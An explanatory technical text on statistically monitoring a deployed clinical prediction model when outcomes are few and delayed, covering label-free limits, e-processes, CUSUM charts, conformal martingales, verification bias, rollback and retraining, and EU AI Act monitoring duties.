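| Share of answers that are right | 86% | 74% |

In World B, a new strain rarely causes fever, while a harmless cold gives some uninfected patients a fever. The model detects one infection a week instead of four, but the patients' records look the same.

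The proof works for any inputs and any model. Let $Z$ be everything the monitor receives, namely the past data, the new inputs and the model's answers. The past data and the distribution of new inputs are the same in both worlds. The model computes its answers from the inputs alone, so the distribution of answers is also the same. The monitor decides on the basis of $Z$, perhaps with some random numbers of its own, and therefore

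$$P_A(\text{alarm}) = P_B(\text{alarm}).$$

If the clinic moves from World A to World B, the left side is the false alarm rate and the right side is the detection rate. A monitor with a 5% false alarm rate would detect the change 5% of the time, no more often than a random alarm. Waiting for more patients doesn't help, because they also look the same in both worlds.

*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) states a similar result for models that rank shares. In its version, the total variation distance between what the monitor would receive in the two worlds limits how far the detection rate can exceed the false alarm rate. If that distance is zero, the monitor can't do better than chance. If concept shift also changes the inputs, the distance is no longer zero. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) therefore counts such mixed shifts as detectable,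 but a drift test would detect only the change in the inputs and could not measure the harm.

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) illustrates the limit with credit data. The researchers altered borrowers' incomes and debts in two versions of the data, and in one version they also reversed between 2% and 20% of the outcomes. Five label-free measures, including drift in the inputs and in the model's confidence, were identical for both versions in all ten periods. The values had to match because none of the measures used the outcomes, so the experiment checks the software and adds no new evidence for the theorem.

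*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) states that concept shift can't be detected without labels. Feature attributions, which measure how much each input contributes to a model's answer, did reveal a concept shift in an artificial example where the inputs were unchanged. But the researchers had first trained a second model on the new outcomes.

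Even when the inputs do change, the same change can affect a model's accuracy differently depending on its cause. Garg and colleagues proved that nobody can determine a model's accuracy on new data without assumptions about how the data shifted. Suppose 45% of infected patients and 5% of uninfected ones have a certain blood marker, and the model flags everyone who has it. When 10% of patients are infected, 9% of all patients have the marker. One week, the share with the marker rises to 13%. An outbreak that doubled the infected share to 20% would have this effect, since $0.20 \times 45\% + 0.80 \times 5\% = 13\%$. The model would then miss 11 infections per 100 patients. But the clinic might instead be seeing more patients with the marker, while the risk of infection is unchanged both for patients who have it and for those who don't. In that case, the model would miss only 5.3 per 100. The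 inputs are identical in both cases, so any method that estimates the model's accuracy correctly in one will get it wrong in the other.

The clinic can often tell which explanation is more likely by checking for a nearby outbreak or a new group of patients. Such checks work less well against people who adapt to the model. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes fraudsters who change their methods without changing the inputs, so label-free monitors can't detect the change. The same could happen with a newly discovered form of misuse if the people behind it learn what ordinary requests look like.

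The clinic could begin to tell World B from World A once it had outcomes for some of the 40 unflagged patients. If it gave a definitive test to ten of them at random each week, it would find at least one infection in 70% of weeks in World B and 25% of weeks in World A. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a small number of known outcomes with the many cases whose outcomes are unknown.

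## Monitoring with few and late outcomes, and responding to an alarm

The clinic gets confirmed outcomes for about five infected patients a week, each 30 days after the patient's visit. It wants to check them every week and act as soon as they show the model has worsened. An ordinary statistical test accounts for only one check.

### Repeated tests and false alarms

Suppose the model catches 90% of infections and the clinic raises an alarm whenever the model misses at least two of a week's five infected patients. This happens by chance in 8.1% of weeks, so the clinic has a 99% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. If it waits for three misses, the chance falls to 36%. But if the model's sensitivity then dropped to 60%, the three-miss rule would raise an alarm in only 32% of weeks.

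Pooling all outcomes since launch doesn't solve the problem, because each new check is another chance to be misled by an unlucky sample. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) demonstrated this in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* with an ordinary confidence limit that was wrong 10% of the time at any single sample size, as intended. When they recalculated the limit as each new case arrived, up to 1,000 cases, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon exceeded 10%.

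The clinic could make each successive test stricter, so that the chances of a false alarm add up to 5% over all future tests. In one such scheme, the chance of a false alarm is 3% on the first test and 0.03% on the tenth. A fall that begins late is then harder to detect, because the later tests are so strict.

*Who Drifted* (2026) used two datasets to compare methods for detecting drift in automatic judges of language-model answers. A rolling z-test, which repeats an ordinary test on the most recent cases, raised false alarms on 75% of the streams without drift in one dataset and 67% in the other. A classical change detector had false alarm rates of 8% and 3%, but it needed separate calibration data and detected one subtle drift in 8% and 40% of streams. A monitor designed for continuous checking kept to its chosen false alarm rate without calibration data, and it was faster than the classical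 detector where both found the drift.

### A running score

The clinic can build such a monitor with simple arithmetic. It chooses the sensitivity that the model should meet, here 90%, and a lower sensitivity that it particularly wants to detect, here 60%. A missed infection is $0.4/0.1 = 4$ times as likely at 60% sensitivity as at 90%, and a caught one is $0.6/0.9 = 2/3$ as likely. The clinic starts a score at 1, multiplies it by 4 for each missed infection and by 2/3 for each caught one, and raises an alarm if the score reaches 20.

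| Infected patient | Model's result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Caught | 0.67 |
| 2 | Missed | 2.67 |
| 3 | Caught | 1.78 |
| 4 | Missed | 7.11 |
| 5 | Missed | 28.4 (alarm) |

The score works like the money of a gambler who starts with one coin and bets that the model has become worse. If the model still catches 90% of infections, the bets are fair, because the average factor is $0.1 \times 4 + 0.9 \times \frac{2}{3} = 1$. If it catches more than 90%, the gambler loses money on average. Whenever gamblers stop, they have on average no more than the one coin they started with, so no more than one in 20 can ever reach 20 coins. This is Ville's inequality:

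$$P(\text{score ever reaches } c) \leq \frac{1}{c}.$$

So the clinic has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how often it checks the score or when it stops. Statisticians call a score with this property an e-process.

After a fall to 60%, the logarithm of the score grows by an average of

$$0.4 \ln 4 + 0.6 \ln \tfrac{2}{3} = 0.31$$

per infected patient. Since $\ln 20$ is 3.0, this suggests an alarm after about ten infected patients. The exact average is about 12, because the score usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it. Half of the time, nine patients are enough.

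Smaller falls take much longer to detect. To look for a fall from 90% to 80%, the clinic would multiply by 2 and 8/9, and the alarm would come after about 75 infected patients, or 15 weeks of arrivals. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) similarly finds, for a more general method, that the expected delay is shorter when the model's loss rises more.

The clinic also has to choose what size of fall to look for. If sensitivity fell to 80% but the clinic used the factors for 60%, the score would tend to shrink and might never reach 20. To avoid this, the clinic can keep separate scores for falls to 60%, 70% and 80% and raise an alarm when their average reaches 20. An average of fair bets is also fair, so the 5% limit still holds. Detecting a fall to 80% would then take about 100 infected patients, compared with 75 using the score for 80% alone.

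### CUSUM charts

The delay of 12 patients applies only if the score is at 1 when the fall begins. After ten good weeks with 45 infections caught and five missed, the score would be about 0.00001. The alarm would then come after about 48 infected patients, or nearly ten weeks of arrivals.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial quality control, solves this by limiting how much earlier good results can offset later bad ones. In the clinic's version, the score resets to 1 whenever it falls below 1. If the score is at 1 when sensitivity drops to 60%, the chart raises an alarm after the outcomes of nine or ten infected patients, on average. Those patients arrive within two weeks, but the last of their outcomes comes 30 days later. By then the clinic has seen about 31 infected patients since the drop, and the model has missed about nine more of them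 than it would have at 90% sensitivity.

In return, the clinic gives up the guarantee that the chance of ever having a false alarm is at most 5%. A chart that always returns to 1 will eventually raise a false alarm. With an alarm level of 20, this happens on average once every 190 infected patients, or about every 38 weeks. Raising the level to 100 reduces false alarms to about one every three years, but it then takes about 15 infected patients to detect a real fall.

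The 30 days account for most of the delay, and changing the alarm level can't shorten them. Having fewer outcomes lengthens the delay. If the clinic confirmed outcomes for only a random fifth of its patients, it would learn of about one infection a week, and the alarm would take about 14 weeks. By then, the model would have missed about 21 extra infections.

### Tracking the loss directly

The clinic's score assumes that it knows which sensitivity to require. Podkopaev and Ramdas start instead from the model's measured performance. They choose a loss, such as the error rate, and a tolerance $\varepsilon$ for how much it may rise. From labelled test cases they calculate an upper limit $U$ on the original loss. As new outcomes arrive, they update a lower limit $L_t$ on the average loss since launch that remains valid at every check. The alarm condition is

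$$L_t > U + \varepsilon.$$

The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the error rates of the two limits. The method requires independent cases and a loss with a fixed maximum, but it allows the data to keep changing and outcomes to arrive late and in batches. In a test with distorted images of handwritten digits, Podkopaev and Ramdas allowed the model's error rate to rise by up to ten percentage points. Of the distortions they tried, only shifting the digits led consistently to an alarm. Shifting also harmed the model most, even though people can easily read shifted digits.

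The paper's simulations used 1,000 labelled cases to set the upper limit. The clinic's test included only ten infections, and the model caught nine, so the original miss rate could have been as high as 44%. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the monitor would raise an alarm only once the new miss rate was clearly above 49%. It would almost certainly never detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 60%, because that is a miss rate of only 40%. The clinic can avoid this by requiring a fixed sensitivity, which the method also allows, but an alarm could then mean that the model had never met the standard.

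Averaging all outcomes since launch also hides late drops in performance. If the miss rate is 10% for 40 weeks and then 40% for ten weeks, the average is only 16%. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test with every case. Like the CUSUM chart, this controls the average time between false alarms instead of the chance of ever having one. Zhang and colleagues build on the same kind of test and also aim to shorten the time to a correct alarm.

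### Weighted conformal martingales

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use conformal scores, which measure how badly the model's answer fits the true outcome. Each new case gets a p-value, the share of scores (its own included) that are at least as high as its own. If nothing has changed, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The monitor bets against this, for instance by multiplying its score by

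$$1 - (p - 0.5).$$

A p-value of 0.1 multiplies the score by 1.4, and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. The score is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its current value as long as nothing has changed. One case can multiply the score by at most 1.5, so reaching an alarm level of 100 takes at least 12 cases.

A standard conformal martingale raises an alarm for any change that affects the scores, even a harmless one. WATCH therefore runs a second martingale that tracks only the inputs. When the second martingale detects a change, WATCH gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones. If the main martingale still raises an alarm, either the inputs have changed too much for this correction or their relation to the outcomes has also changed (concept shift). If the main martingale raises an alarm but the second has detected no change in the inputs, the likely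 cause is concept shift.

Prinster and colleagues compared detection delays for neural networks that predict quantities such as medical spending. The table gives the average number of cases between a harmful concept shift and the alarm.

| Dataset | WATCH, at most 1% chance of ever having a false alarm | Podkopaev and Ramdas, same limit | WATCH, restarting version | Podkopaev and Ramdas, restarting version |
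|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was three to five times as fast as Podkopaev and Ramdas' method when both had to limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. When both only had to average at least 20,000 cases between false alarms, WATCH was clearly faster on one dataset and about as fast on the others. Unweighted martingales were just as fast as WATCH, so the weighting does not explain its speed. In this comparison, Podkopaev and Ramdas' method also tests something more specific, which is whether too many prediction intervals miss the true value.

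The guarantee requires correct weights, which are hard to estimate from few patients. It also requires that new cases not depend on the order of earlier cases, though they may depend on which cases those were. Prinster and colleagues left this condition out of the first four versions of the paper and added it after finding a counterexample with three observations. They say their experiments are unaffected. At the clinic, 116 patients would arrive in little more than two weeks, but only about 12 of them would be infected. The delays in the table also assume that each outcome is available immediately.

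### Choosing which cases to check

If the clinic suspects that the model fails for a particular group, it can learn more by testing patients from that group than by testing at random. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) let the auditor choose each new case after seeing all earlier results. Their simplest score has the same form as the clinic's. Its null hypothesis is that the system meets the standard in every group above a minimum size. If that hypothesis is true, the score doesn't rise on average, whichever groups the auditor chooses. Better versions estimate the failure rate as testing proceeds and allow for the time the auditor needs to find a group in which the system performs poorly.

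Because testing often ends with a clean result, this method uses a second score to check whether the auditor's search has failed to find a weak group. That score can start only after a fixed number of cases, and the researchers proved that no valid test can do better than chance before then. A passed audit shows only that this auditor found nothing, unless the search method would eventually find any weak group that exists.

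One experiment audited a language model that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% depending on the kind of information. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak kinds. In a partly simulated experiment, an auditor who already knew the weak group needed as few as 15 to 25 cases. The clinic shouldn't plan with these figures unless it has a good idea of which group is weak. It also can't use deliberately chosen cases to estimate the model's overall sensitivity.

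### Outcomes that depend on the model

All these methods can go wrong if the model influences which outcomes become known. Suppose the clinic orders a definitive test only for flagged patients. Every confirmed infection is then one that the model caught, so the running score is multiplied by 2/3 each time and never triggers an alarm, even if the model misses most infections. Medical statisticians call this verification bias. Some missed patients will return when they get worse, but others may recover or go to another hospital.

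The remedy is to test some unflagged patients at random. Suppose that sensitivity has fallen to 60% and the clinic tests every flagged patient and a random fifth of the others. In ten weeks it confirms about 30 caught infections and finds four of the 20 missed ones. The raw figures give a sensitivity of $30/34 = 88\%$, which looks almost normal. But each missed infection in the sample stands for five, so the correct estimate is

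$$\frac{30}{30 + 5 \times 4} = 60\%.$$

The running score also needs new factors, because missed infections are now a much smaller share of confirmed infections. With this sampling, the factors are 5.4 for a missed infection and 0.90 for a caught one. The alarm comes somewhat sooner than if the clinic tested a fifth of all patients, because the clinic now has the outcomes of all flagged patients.

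Random selection matters because nurses choosing whom to test would probably pick patients who looked ill, and the clinic then wouldn't know how many missed infections each discovered one represented. The clinic may test some groups more often than others, as long as it records each patient's chance of selection. A label-free alarm is a good reason to test more patients for a few weeks.

Early antibiotics cause a different bias. Suppose the model still catches 4.5 of the five infections a week, but treatment prevents a third of the caught infections from being confirmed. The clinic then records an average of 3 caught and 0.5 missed infections a week, so sensitivity appears to be 86% instead of 90%. The average factor of the score rises from 1 to 1.14, and the 5% limit on false alarms no longer holds.

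Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, studied whether a hospital can avoid this bias by monitoring only untreated patients. This doesn't work for sensitivity, because untreated patients mostly have low estimates. It can work for calibration, for example by checking whether about 5% of untreated patients with an estimate of 5% turn out to be infected. For this to work, either the decision to treat must depend only on the estimate and other recorded facts, or any unrecorded reasons for treating must distort the outcomes by the same amount throughout.

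Their simulations also showed how clinicians' trust in the model can delay an alarm. If clinicians treat nearly everyone whose estimated risk exceeds 50%, few untreated patients with high estimates remain. Greater trust led to substantially longer delays when the change mainly affected high-risk patients, but made little difference when the change affected low-risk patients just as much.

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compared CUSUM charts for a model that predicts hospital readmission. A chart that ignored the effect of treatment detected changes fastest in some of the 12 simulated settings and was among the slowest in others. Among the charts that accounted for treatment, the most powerful checked subgroups for overconfident predictions. Assigning treatment at random helped only when the change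 affected patients who got the less common treatment. The clinic could hardly withhold antibiotics at random, but an extra test for an unflagged patient raises fewer ethical problems.

Some outcomes can also take longer to arrive than others. A flagged patient may have a laboratory result within two days, while a missed infection is discovered only when the patient returns three weeks later. The clinic would then see almost only successes in the first weeks after launch. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) explains that such delays break most sequential methods, because treatment changes which outcomes are known at a given time. The clinic can avoid the problem by waiting until all of a week's patients have passed the 30 days, then adding them to the score in order of arrival.

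### Limited use at launch

Even a good monitor can't stop the model from missing infections before the alarm, but the clinic can reduce how many it misses by using the model for only some patients at first. Suppose the clinic uses the model for a random fifth of patients, gives all of them a definitive test, and has nurses assess the rest as before. If the model's sensitivity is really 60%, the alarm still takes about 14 weeks. In that time, the model assesses only about 14 infected patients and misses about four more of them than a model with 90% sensitivity would. Using the model for everyone and testing a random fifth takes just as long and needs the same number of tests, but the model misses about 21 extra infections rather than four.

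The clinic also needs a rule for when to use the model more widely. It can track the same score without resetting it to 1, and expand use if the score falls to 1/20, which means the results are at least 20 times as likely at 90% sensitivity as at 60%. Eight caught infections in a row are enough, and a model with 90% sensitivity needs about 14 infected patients on average to get there. This is the two-boundary test that Abraham Wald published in 1945. A score of 1/20 shows that sensitivity is probably above 60%, but not that it is 90%, so the clinic should keep the CUSUM chart running.

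Unlike a silent trial, limited use also shows how nurses react to the model's answers.

### Alarm levels and fallback

The clinic should decide on its alarm levels and responses before launch. If it chose an alarm level of 40 only after the score had reached 22, its false alarm calculations would no longer apply. It can link weaker signals to less demanding responses, as in this example. The frequencies assume a CUSUM chart with outcomes for all infected patients.

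| Signal | Response | Frequency while sensitivity is still 90% |
|---|---|---|
| A label-free monitor raises an alarm | Test half of the unflagged patients for two weeks | Depends on the monitor |
| The score reaches 5 | Test all patients, and have a doctor review each missed infection | About every 9 weeks |
| The score reaches 20 | Stop relying on the model, and have nurses assess all patients | About every 38 weeks |

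After a fall to 60%, the score takes about six infected patients to reach 5, so the extra tests would usually begin before the final alarm.

Full fallback takes 12.5 hours of nursing time a week, at 15 minutes per patient, and the clinic has to keep that time available. It should also compare the fallback with the failing model. If nurses working alone recognise only 60% of infections, replacing a model that also catches 60% would not catch any more. It may be better to keep the model's alerts and have nurses assess everyone it doesn't flag. If nurses recognised 60% of the infections that the model misses, the two together would catch $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 84\%$. The true figure could be lower, because nurses may tend to miss the same infections as the model.

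If the failure began with a software update or a new version of the model, the clinic can roll back to the previous version. It should therefore keep the old model, its thresholds and the code that prepares the data, and practise restoring them together. A rollback doesn't help against a new strain, because the old version was trained on the same outdated patient data.

When the alarm comes, the clinic has already sent home about 180 unflagged patients from the past 30 days who have no confirmed outcome. Eight or nine of them probably have an infection that the model missed. The clinic could call all 180, starting with the oldest or those with other illnesses.

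### Diagnosis after an alarm

When the alarm goes off, the clinic typically knows of only about four missed infections since performance fell. That is too few for a statistical analysis of the cause, but a doctor and an engineer can review all four in an afternoon. They should start with the data, because a fault there is often quick to find and fix. They can compare the stored inputs with the original laboratory reports, look for recent changes in units or software, and rerun some old records to see whether the estimates have changed. In the Toronto silent trial, where the model did no better than chance, the cause was the image file format.

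If the data is correct, the next step is to find out who the missed patients were. Four patients from the new care home would suggest that the model can't handle this group, and the clinic could exclude the care home from the model's operating range and keep using the model for other patients. Four ordinary patients without a fever would suggest a new strain, which the laboratory might be able to confirm much sooner than the clinic could from its own statistics. The two martingales in WATCH can help distinguish these explanations, but if both the patients and the strain have changed, they may indicate only the change in patients.

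The clinic may also find no cause, since some alarms are false. Over the next month, it will learn the outcomes of about 21 more infected patients who visited before the alarm. The model will have missed about two of them if its sensitivity is still 90%, or eight or nine if its sensitivity has fallen to 60%. The clinic can wait for these outcomes before it uses the model fully again.

### Retraining on a few new outcomes

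A flexible model retrained on recent patients to fix the problem could easily overfit a handful of missed infections. Even if it then caught all five infections in the following week, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 55%.

Retraining is more dangerous when outcomes are known only for selected patients. If the clinic records untested patients as uninfected, patients whose infections the model missed enter the new training data as healthy. The retrained model would learn to miss similar patients with even more confidence. The clinic should retrain only on patients with a confirmed outcome, and weight each randomly tested patient to account for the untested patients he or she represents.

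Simulations by Feng, Gossmann and colleagues show both the benefits and the risks of retraining. Alarms came later for a continually retrained model than for an unchanged one. After a large change, the median alarm came 80 observations later. After a small change, fewer than half of the runs raised an alarm, often because retraining had corrected the model before enough evidence had accumulated. On real data from surgical patients, an unchanged model that predicted nausea and vomiting set off an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a continually retrained one stayed well calibrated.

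But retraining can also cause faults when nothing else has changed. In a simulation with stable data and a target alarm rate of 10%, continually retrained models built from decision trees set off alarms in 19% or 24% of runs, depending on the scale used to measure the change. The retraining had not kept their risk estimates accurate.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues also recommend using separate data for retraining and monitoring. Otherwise, the model would be judged on outcomes that had helped shape it, and the statistical guarantees could fail. If the clinic split its five weekly infections evenly between the two uses, the monitor would need about four weeks of arrivals instead of two to detect a fall to 60%.

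A small correction, such as lowering the alert threshold or raising the odds of every risk estimate by the same factor, needs less data than a new model. *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (2026) describes how to test such a correction if the developers choose it before they see the outcomes used to test it. They keep another running score. For each new patient, they multiply it by the probability that the corrected model gave to the true outcome, divided by the probability that the old model gave to it. If a correction raises a patient's risk from 5% to 15%, the factor is 3 if the patient turns out to be infected and $0.85/0.95 = 0.89$ if not. A score of 20 would be strong evidence against the old estimates and in favour of the correction. If the clinic adjusted the correction after seeing those outcomes, the score would be too high.

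The clinic should treat a corrected or retrained model as a new one, limiting its use at first and restarting its score at 1.

### The monitoring duty in the EU AI Act

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act makes this kind of follow-up a legal duty for providers of high-risk AI systems. They must have a post-market monitoring system that collects and analyses performance data throughout the AI system's lifetime, to check whether it still meets the Act's requirements. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 has postponed those requirements. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which define high-risk systems and set their requirements. Article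 72 is in a different chapter, but providers have no requirements to monitor against until those sections apply. A system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards.
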